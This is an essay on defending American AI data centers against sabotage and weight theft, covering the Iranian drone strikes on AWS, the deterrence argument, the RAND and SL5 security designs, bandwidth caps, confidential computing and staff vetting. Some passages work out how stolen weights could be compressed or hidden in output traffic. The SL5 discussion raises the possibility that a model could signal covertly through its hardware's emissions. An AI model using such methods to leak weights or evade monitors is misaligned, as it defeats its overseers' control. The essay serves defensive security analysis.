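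The length of a customer's outage depended on where it kept its data. Customers with backups in other regions could resume as soon as they had moved, and AWS said in September that most had done so. The buildings took much longer to repair. On April 30, Amazon expected the work to last several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS was still replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". By then the damage in Bahrain covered several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore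 Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

The strikes also exposed a limit of the security conditions in export licenses. A license can require guards, vetting and rooms without windows, but Brookings notes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the computers' physical safety. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but didn't carry out the threat. Keeping chips out of the region protects them from drones better than rules about how to guard them there. The AI Diffusion Rule's country caps would have kept some chips out.

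### What the strikes imply for clusters at home

The strikes on the Gulf data centers are weak evidence of how likely an attack on American soil is. Those data centers were within easy range of Iran, which was already fighting for its survival. Virginia is a long way from Iran, and a state that openly bombed Virginia would be at war with the United States. The strikes are better evidence of how much damage a few cheap drones can do and how long the repairs take.

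Bisnow, a property news site, considers a ballistic missile barrage unlikely but takes drones more seriously. Ukraine has smuggled short-range drones into Russia and launched them at targets it could not otherwise have reached. Someone could try the same inside the United States or from a nearby country. CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict* says Iran might hire criminals for attacks in the United States, as it has in Europe, but finds the United States especially vulnerable in cyberspace.

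The American Security Project expects Americans to carry out most physical attacks on domestic data centers, so foreign states may not be the main physical danger. It says protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. Operators don't have to report break-ins, so nobody has a good count of them, and a foreign state could hide its involvement behind a local culprit.

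After an attack, a bank can move its software to another AWS region in days or weeks, but a training run that needs 100,000 tightly connected chips can move only if another cluster of that size is free. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that experts worry national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in wartime. A developer that has stored recent checkpoints elsewhere keeps most of the work and loses mainly time.

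The largest sites concentrate the risk. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect such campuses to become "strategic high value targets". Concrete and air defense would help somewhat, but Brookings warns that they are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power lines outside the fence.

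An enemy could also argue that an American cluster was a lawful target. RUSI explains that international law protects a civilian data center, but one that also does military work can lose that protection if the military gain from striking it outweighs the civilian harm. The US military runs its Maven targeting system on AWS and uses Anthropic's Claude. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the data centers it hit were doing military work. It may have struck them to frighten investors and disrupt daily life. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech doubts that this changes the nature of warfare, but concludes that data centers are now targets even when they don't directly support an army.

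### The argument that rivals will sabotage the leader

Iran attacked data centers during a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will also have a reason to attack them in peacetime if one country comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a rival loses whether that country loses control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keeps control and may be able to dominate everyone else. The rival will therefore prefer to disable the project before it is finished.

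Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disabling an AI data center is fairly easy. No current defense can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and a rival could threaten a different target instead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect every government that understands this to anticipate sabotage if it races for dominance, and to hold back. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

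In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying giant data centers. They also want governments to make clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses, allow inspections, and build data centers far from cities. They argue that a perfectly protected American cluster would be dangerous, because a rival that could no longer sabotage it quietly might feel forced to take more drastic action. They still want strong protection for model weights, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

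*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the assumption that sabotage will stay easy, since a large, well-funded and perhaps state-backed project might not be very vulnerable to hackers, especially once AI improves surveillance. If such projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation the paper considers "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably agree about the danger, which is why they oppose fortification. But developers have strong commercial reasons to keep hackers out, and no treaty stops them.

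*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that a regime of threatened sabotage may come about by default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it, and both conditions are doubtful. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for superintelligence may look from outside much like a run for next year's chatbot. A government may wait too long for proof or, acting without it, attack a commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections for this reason, but the standoff would have to hold without them until rivals agreed.

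The argument explains why a state might attempt sabotage better than it predicts that one will. A state that believed its survival was at stake would surely consider sabotage, but the prediction also depends on that state recognizing when to act and trusting that its attack wouldn't start a war.

### Whether chip controls make sabotage more likely

Chip denial is meant to keep the United States ahead, and on this argument being far ahead invites attack. But denial might also leave a rival less able to attack. One way to compare these effects is to suppose that a rival sabotages a cluster if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what the rival gains by delaying the leader, and *C* is the harm it expects from retaliation.

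A wider lead raises *B*. Chip denial may also lower *C*, because a country with few large clusters has less to lose if its victim retaliates in kind. The United States could retaliate in other ways, but the sabotage is "mutual" partly because both sides have something similar to protect.

The case for chip controls therefore depends on *p*. The table uses the escalation steps from *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the last column is an estimate of how much a shortage of AI chips would hinder an attacker.

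| Step | Example | Effect of a chip shortage on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | Small |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run | Moderate, if the attacker relies on its own AI to find flaws |
| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data center or its power plant | Small to moderate |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Very small |
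| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers, or threatening other assets | Very small |

The Volt Typhoon break-ins support the low estimates. If the hackers had been inside American networks for five years by February 2024, they got in before the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. Those controls can't have provoked the original break-ins, and a shortage of chips didn't prevent them. Iran, which has never been able to buy advanced AI chips freely, disabled two Amazon data centers with drones.

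Better AI would help attackers with the covert methods, so chip denial could give defenders some time against them. But Chinese models trail by half a year in hacking ability, and a small-town utility can easily take longer than that to replace a vulnerable controller.

Chip controls probably increase the motive for sabotage more than they reduce the means. The increase in motive may still be modest. A lead of half a year is hardly dominance, and much of it may have nothing to do with chips. Chinese developers also learn a good deal from American models by distillation, and they would lose that source if the clusters stopped running. The balance would change if American companies pulled far ahead, because *B* would then grow quickly while *p* stayed much the same.

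### Campaigns against data center construction

The cheapest way to stop a cluster is to prevent its construction. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that operators working for Beijing had run covert campaigns to manipulate the American debate about AI, including data centers, and that it had banned the accounts involved (summarized in FDD, 2026). That August, the Cato Institute responded to reports that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media had also tried to influence the debate.

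*Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026) makes the broader accusation that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" opposition to data centers. Edward Owen is a former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that published the commentary. His three main pieces of evidence vary widely in quality.

In the best example, Owen cites a New York Times report that Chinese actors used ChatGPT to draw comic strips about rich data center owners stealing from local residents, and tried to pass them off as the work of a Maryland news outlet. This deception fits OpenAI's findings.

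For his second example, Owen cites a May study by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group. It linked campaigns against data centers to organizations funded by Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based billionaire whom Owen describes as close to the Chinese Communist Party. Owen doesn't say how much money went to those campaigns or show that Beijing directed it.

The third is an April visit to the Capitol by two Chinese academics, whom Senator Bernie Sanders had invited to speak about AI safety. Because they were invited and spoke openly, the visit is poor evidence of a covert campaign. In *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026), an expert named Chan says of Chinese scholars who advise their government that anyone holding such a discussion would want the people who matter in China's debate to attend. Graham Webster of Stanford says in the same article that the activity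 described in a report on Chinese influence doesn't match known Chinese campaigns. English-language Chinese media routinely pick up stories that American media are already covering.

On November 3, 2026, voters favored restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, a 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang accept that Chinese influence campaigns have promoted such restrictions, but say this doesn't prove the campaigns influenced anyone's vote. Showing an effect on votes would require comparing places where many people saw the posts with similar places where few did. Owen makes no such comparison, and he concedes that Chinese propaganda won't derail the administration's plans, though it may make them more expensive.

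Americans have many reasons of their own to object to data centers. Hannas and Chang list electricity prices, water, land, noise, public subsidies, and the question of who pays and who benefits. Brookings adds that data centers create few jobs and notes that bills for statewide moratoriums have support from both parties. Shared local complaints explain a result of 40 out of 41, in places so far apart, more easily than a few covert accounts do. Foreign operators may have joined an argument that would have happened anyway. Treating opponents as Beijing's dupes would leave their complaints unanswered, and Hannas and Chang warn that overreaction can weaken the industry a government means to defend.

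Export controls have almost no bearing on such campaigns. The operators who drew comics with ChatGPT were using an American model over the internet, which BIS has not traditionally considered an export, and OpenAI found and banned the accounts behind the campaigns. A campaign against construction could affect where the next cluster is built, though it can't damage one that is already running. Brookings lists local opposition among the pressures that may push construction overseas. An American company needs BIS's permission to ship many of its chips there, and in the Gulf, at least, Iranian drones can reach them.

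## Engineering measures proposed to secure clusters

The way an owner builds and runs a domestic cluster might stop an intruder who is already inside it, which neither an export license nor a chip shortage in the intruder's own country can do. Engineers have proposed measures meant to hold off even the most capable states, and most of these make a cluster safer by making it less convenient to use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists availability, outside connections and the presence of people among what a designer must weigh against protection.

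### RAND's secure inference data center

In August 2026, RAND published a design for secure inference data centers, which would run models trained elsewhere. The design is meant to reach SL5, the security level intended to stop a leading state's top-priority operation. It divides the facility into separate zones, connects them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between them.

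Separate zones limit what an intruder gains from a single break-in. In an ordinary data center, the gateway that receives customers' questions may share a network with the servers that hold the model weights, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can try to reach those servers. If the gateway is in its own zone, the intruder finds customers' questions and answers there, but no weights.

The one-way links, called data diodes, typically have a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. Even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends can't send data backward through the link. But the receiver also can't confirm that a message arrived, as most internet software expects, so engineers need special software that repeats messages or corrects errors.

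A model that answers questions needs data to flow both ways, for example in through one diode and out through another. The outgoing diode could also carry stolen weights, so something has to check what passes through it. RAND proposes "formally verified" protocols for this. Formal verification proves that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a filter forwards only text messages below a certain length, and never more than a thousand a minute.

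A formal proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification ignores the timing of answers, a compromised server could leak data by varying the delays between them. Proofs also take so much work that engineers can apply them to small components but not to a whole AI accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors. RAND therefore proposes keeping features to a minimum and reserving formal methods for the components that need the most assurance.

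The operator of such a facility relies on the physical construction of the diodes and the proofs behind the filters. This works only if the installed hardware matches the design. The operator doesn't need to trust the accelerators as much, because a compromised one could send data out only through the links that the diodes and filters control. But anyone who can enter the building might add a cable, so the design also depends on restricting physical access.

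RAND's design doesn't cover training, because the facility would run fixed software, while researchers constantly change their training code and bring in enormous amounts of new data. A state could therefore steal a model, or the methods behind it, from the cluster where the developer trained it. The design also protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so it wouldn't keep the facility running through a drone attack or a long blackout.

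RAND says operators can build these facilities today with proven technologies. But it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the design has not yet been tested against a real attacker.

### A draft standard that covers training

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is also trying to protect training. Its members include security engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. In March 2026 it published a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

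The draft is mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such developers would increasingly get value from using their models internally rather than from serving customers. They could then run the models on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the outside world.

Within this network, only machines in "weight enclaves" could read the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave would occupy a single site, where the model would be trained, fine-tuned and run. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a digital signature before running in an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. Experiments that the model designed would run elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules.

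Training inside one enclave could run at full speed, because the data limits apply at its boundary. Training across several sites would be much harder, because copies of the model have to exchange updates as they train. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would be about 1.3 terabytes, with one roughly every 10 seconds. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted drives.

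Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange updates this way once a day. A method called DiLoCo already lets sites train separately for a while between exchanges. In a small experiment, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had two servers exchange updates every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between them from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 10 seconds a step, a daily exchange would mean about 8,600 steps between updates, 17 times as many as in the experiment. The draft leaves open whether any method can train a leading model under these conditions.

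### Limits on outgoing data

If an intruder gets through everything else, the draft relies on a cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still works even if the intruder controls the computers inside and sets off no alarm.

Limiting outbound bandwidth can help protect model weights because the files are large, but it is less suited to protecting a training method, which may fit in a few pages of text. A 1-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

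| Speed of the outgoing link | Full file, 1 TB | Compressed file, 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 8 months |

The last column shows the effect of compression. A thief who rounds each parameter from 16 bits to 4 before sending the file cuts its size by three quarters, so a company that bases its cap on the size of the uncompressed file would overestimate how long it has to notice a theft.

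A bandwidth cap doesn't prevent a slow leak. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted any connection through which a model could leak within six months. For a 1-terabyte model, the threshold would have been about half a megabit per second, so even the 93-day link would have been too fast. Chinese hackers have stayed in American infrastructure networks for years, and an intruder that patient could copy a model out under almost any practical cap. But the model loses value in the meantime, because its developer and others release better ones.

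The cap has to apply to every route out, including the management network and the backup system. If ten links each carry 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses them all needs about nine days. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) similarly states that devices monitoring a data center's traffic work only if they intercept nearly all communication.

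Legitimate traffic is the greatest difficulty in capping outgoing data for a company with many customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running a large model produces up to about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte leaves in about eight days. A cluster with 100,000 such chips would produce about 2 gigabytes per second, or 1 terabyte in just over eight minutes. The company can't set a cap below that rate without turning customers away. If an intruder hid stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic, 1 terabyte of model weights would leave in about 14 hours. At 0.01 percent, it would take about 58 days.

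Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest several ways to reduce that output, such as deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside run it. These methods suit internal research better than a public chatbot. The draft does not set specific speed limits, because they depend on the model's size and the expected attacker.

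*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, estimates that equipment to record traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center, or under $200,000 for a $2 billion site. Recording the traffic between servers inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $4 million to $30 million. These estimates are for checking compliance with international agreements, but a company trying to detect theft would need similar equipment.

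### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage or in transit over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, an intruder with administrator access can then read the weights from memory. Confidential computing isolates part of the memory so that even the server's operating system can't read it.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how a graphics chip protects model weights in a region of its memory surrounded by hardware firewalls. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them into that region only after its security components have verified the surrounding system.

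The owner of the weights also needs to know what program will use them. In a process called attestation, the hardware uses a key that only it holds to sign a statement of which code is running. The owner can withhold the decryption key unless that code is on an approved list, so an intruder who altered the program to copy the weights would not receive the key.

RAND's 2024 study strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when it is available, notes Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Irregular also worked with Anthropic on a design for running models this way. Anthropic describes one version for accelerators with built-in protection and another that uses a protected area on the server's main processor as a bridge to accelerators without it.

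Nvidia says confidential computing keeps models "cryptographically protected throughout the entire lifecycle of execution". But Thiergart and colleagues write that in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation of memory and the checks on code depend on the server's main processor, so a flaw there can expose the accelerator too. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The model's weights have to be unencrypted in the computing cores, where someone with the right equipment and enough time in the server room might reach them.

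An attacker might also misuse approved code by controlling the order of small operations that may be harmless alone, so that together they copy data out. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in chips that accept only an approved sequence of operations. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way and doesn't require trusting the main processor. Another approach is to merge many operations into one large program and verify that it can't leak data. This requires no help from the chip maker but complicates the developer's software.

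Developers also use several kinds of chips, each with its own security design. OpenAI, for example, announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to add to its Nvidia chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, observes that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

Experience with commercial services is not very encouraging so far. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes users' questions on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently a company that runs models only on protected hardware, although such companies handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. This single case doesn't show that the hardware failed,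 because the leak may have occurred before the question reached the protected machine. The leak also involved users' data, not model weights.

### Leaking signals, tampering and trusted staff

Shielding can block some of the signals that hardware gives off. The SL5 draft requires metal shielding around rooms that hold sensitive systems, and power equipment that prevents outsiders from learning anything from the electricity supply. Racks that handle the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. According to the draft, shielding the racks also guards against the possibility that an advanced AI model might learn to communicate secretly by varying its own hardware's emissions.

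Pipes, cables and air ducts all have to pass through the shield without leaving gaps, which is harder in a building full of liquid-cooled racks. Shielding also doesn't stop a malicious program on the same hardware from measuring small delays. Allowing only signed code to run in an enclave helps more against such programs. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against leaking signals, and says independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding.

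Tamper detection is meant to catch an attacker who opens or modifies a chip. When a sensor detects interference, the chip can erase its keys and other secrets. The draft proposes extending this protection to the computing cores and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys. Because a chip altered at the factory may pass its own checks, the draft also calls for protection during manufacturing and for tests on a sample of chips before the operator accepts them. As with transceivers, a sample could miss a few altered units.

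People who handle the model weights are harder to check than chips are. The draft sorts staff into five levels. Only those at the highest level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they would need a second authorized person present at all times. Two people would also have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, which the operator could enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

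Suppose a company has 50 such people, and a foreign service has an independent 1 percent chance of recruiting each one. The chance of recruiting at least one is about 39 percent, but the chance of recruiting at least two is only about 9 percent, and those two would still have to work together. The real benefit of requiring two people is probably smaller, because one person can deceive or pressure a colleague, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

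Under the draft, employees would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances. But a private company can't consult intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 without government help.

### The weaknesses found in encryption

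Many of these measures depend on cryptography to encrypt the links between sites, sign approved code and verify the identity of chips. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

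A cluster's owner therefore can't tell exactly which of its systems are affected. Post-quantum standards mainly replace the methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and sign data. Companies usually encrypt large stored files with a different kind of cipher, so an encrypted copy of the weights may still be safe. But if the company sent the file's key over a link with vulnerable encryption, a thief who recovered the key could open the file.

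Links are the more urgent problem. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If they have recorded a transfer of model weights between two sites, they can keep the recording until they can break the encryption. Switching to new encryption algorithms next year won't protect that recording, although the model may be out of date by the time anyone can read it.

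The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between facilities. This guards against a mistake or backdoor in one supplier's product, but it helps much less if both devices rely on the same weak mathematics. Even before the announcement, Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether long-distance links could ever be safe against a leading state. For traffic from weight enclaves, the draft also requires physically protected cables, even when the data is encrypted. That requirement now looks more valuable, though it is much easier to protect cables between neighboring buildings than between Virginia and Texas.

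Hardware may be difficult to update, and the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An accelerator that checks its firmware with a key built in at the factory could have this problem if the signature method turns out to be weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency wants operators of national security systems to be able to replace algorithms quickly, ahead of a January 1 deadline. Commercial clusters don't have to meet that deadline, but their owners could look for the same flexibility when they buy equipment.

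Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the switch to post-quantum cryptography on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including the cloud operators Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, backed the government's call for everyone to switch faster.

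### Standards under development and what companies have in place

Cluster owners have few suitable security standards to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used ones were not designed with AI training in mind. IAPS proposes a standard for AI data centers that would start with today's best practices and add stricter levels until it could stop attacks by sophisticated states. Companies could then use it to show insurers, investors and customers how secure they are.

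IAPS would give the job to NIST's Computer Security Division, working with the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and others. Guo and Tomlinson, from those two parts of NIST, published their draft analysis in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It offers only basic recommendations so far and is meant to prepare for later guidelines.

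More detailed standards are coming from outside the government. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL5 draft is an "overlay" that adds requirements to NIST's existing catalog of security controls, so companies that already use the catalog wouldn't have to start again. A weakness of the draft is that a company's own security chief would certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether that gives outsiders much assurance.

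Companies disclose only some of their security measures. Anthropic limits outgoing data as part of ASL-3, its security level for more dangerous models, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Anthropic also describes confidential computing as part of its effort to protect its model weights. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a private way of running models on protected hardware, according to Miller. In their December statement, both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models but gave no details.

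In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. The estimate was a personal judgment and is now a year and a half old, but the September 2026 break-in at OpenAI's code repository is consistent with it.

### Costs, delays and daily use

The delays may matter more than the price of equipment. Chip makers have to include security features before finalizing a design, and Thiergart and colleagues expect those features to take years to develop. Shielded buildings also need early planning, and IAPS notes that adding security later costs more than including it from the start. A company that orders an ordinary cluster in 2026 may therefore be unable to bring it up to SL5 in 2028 at any price. The task force wants developers to prepare now so that by 2028 or 2029 they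 could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Research would slow down too. An engineer who changed one line of a training program would have to get the new version tested and signed before it could run in an enclave. Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Government clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of its engineers aren't American citizens, and few want to move to a data center in the desert. The 2026 draft includes measures meant to avoid some of these problems, such as secure offices in cities like San Francisco and freer experiments outside the enclaves. It doesn't estimate how much research would still slow down.

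These requirements may put SL5 out of reach for a system in daily use. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could run models for users at all at that level. RAND's 2026 design suggests that one could, for a limited group of users who accept fixed software and few connections. An emergency service or an intelligence agency might accept those limits, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users couldn't operate under them, and neither could a cluster that rents spare capacity to the public.

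A developer could keep its unreleased models and research in an isolated facility and protect its public products less strictly. This would give the strongest protection to what a foreign state most wants to steal. But commercial pressure works against it, because a company earns nothing from customers until it moves a model to the less secure clusters that serve the public. The copy of the weights in those clusters would then be the easiest to steal.

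## Government measures proposed alongside export licensing

Commercial pressure also affects how much a developer spends on security. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its best model to a foreign state. The theft would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and the whole country $10 billion, including the harm to competitors and national security. A security program that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk, saving an average of $50 million a year for the developer and $500 million for the country. The developer would have no financial reason to pay for the program, even though it would save the country 2.5 times its cost.

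These figures are invented, but they illustrate why IAPS expects companies to underinvest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls this underinvestment a "clear market failure" and attributes it partly to competition among American developers, because one that stops to defend itself against the best state hackers may fall behind those that don't. A rule that bound all American developers would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against Chinese competitors.

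The argument is stronger for theft than for sabotage, because a company loses revenue at once when its cluster stops working but may never notice a theft.

The argument is about companies and doesn't prove that governments would do better. IAPS acknowledges that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, warns against designing the most hardened system imaginable while ignoring the incentives of the companies and staff who would have to use it.

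Export licensing can't correct the underinvestment at home. CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) argued that chip controls alone could not preserve the American lead, and recommended that the incoming Trump administration work with companies to improve data center security. Since then, officials and outside writers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Threat intelligence and incident reports

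A company can see attacks on its own network, but an intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service plans to attack next. War on the Rocks (2025) quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray as saying the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, or about 730 a year across the whole economy. An AI developer would want to know which of those cases concern AI. Export licensing doesn't provide this information because license applications describe buyers and shipments.

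An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposed giving AI developers classified briefings like those that power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure already get. It also proposed that the President make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping it, and that the industry set up a center for exchanging warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan endorsed such a center in July 2025. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino, recommends that the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and to data centers that hold model weights.

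President Trump adopted part of this in June 2026. A June 2 executive order called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, practice attacks, staff vetting, joint research and better physical and digital security for data centers.

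NSPM-11 is the most direct federal commitment to the security of domestic clusters so far. But companies can decline the help, and the agencies can offer only what their budgets allow. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to publish which companies have joined or what help those companies have received, so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed since October.

IAPS says most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents to the government, which is why OpenAI could keep its 2023 break-in from the FBI. IAPS wants the Department of Homeland Security to cover AI data centers in its rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. This 2022 law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident once the rule applies to them. IAPS also wants companies to share near misses, which can reveal as much about an attacker's methods as successful attacks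 do.

Some states have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law makes large developers publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but it requires them to report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model for its own researchers would probably cause neither, so the company could lawfully keep the theft secret.

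Companies may have become warier of telling the US government about their models since the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which reportedly followed a warning from another American company. A developer might reasonably fear that reporting a dangerous weakness would lead to an export order. The 2022 law addresses a similar fear by generally barring agencies from using a company's incident report to take action against it. The voluntary partnerships would probably work better with the same protection.

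### Staff screening without a nationality test

The rule on deemed exports sorts engineers by nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes looking mainly at each person's conduct and access instead. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get a deeper review of their travel, business ties and contacts with foreign governments. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, with continued checks after hiring.

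The article also recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In most industries it is enough to record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

Limiting the strictest checks to a few people also reduces the number of innocent people flagged. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees work for a foreign service, and a check catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Checking all employees would catch four spies and wrongly flag about 100 innocent people. Checking only the 100 people who can copy the weights would wrongly flag about two. However, it would miss any spy outside that group, so this approach protects the weights better than training methods, which far more employees know.

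State law complicates such checks. In California, where most leading developers are headquartered, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its scope, obtain written consent and offer the candidate a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Under NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the California rules for a narrow set of jobs, which it hasn't done. Relying on a government recommendation could be unfair, since a rejected engineer might have no way to find out the reason or correct a mistake.

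Members of the administration considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. They argued that vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law requires citizens to help China's intelligence services.

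The senators are right that vetting has limits. A researcher with a spotless record may still give in if the police later visit a parent in Shanghai. But a ban would also exclude everyone who would have refused, and it would not stop foreign services from bribing or deceiving Americans.

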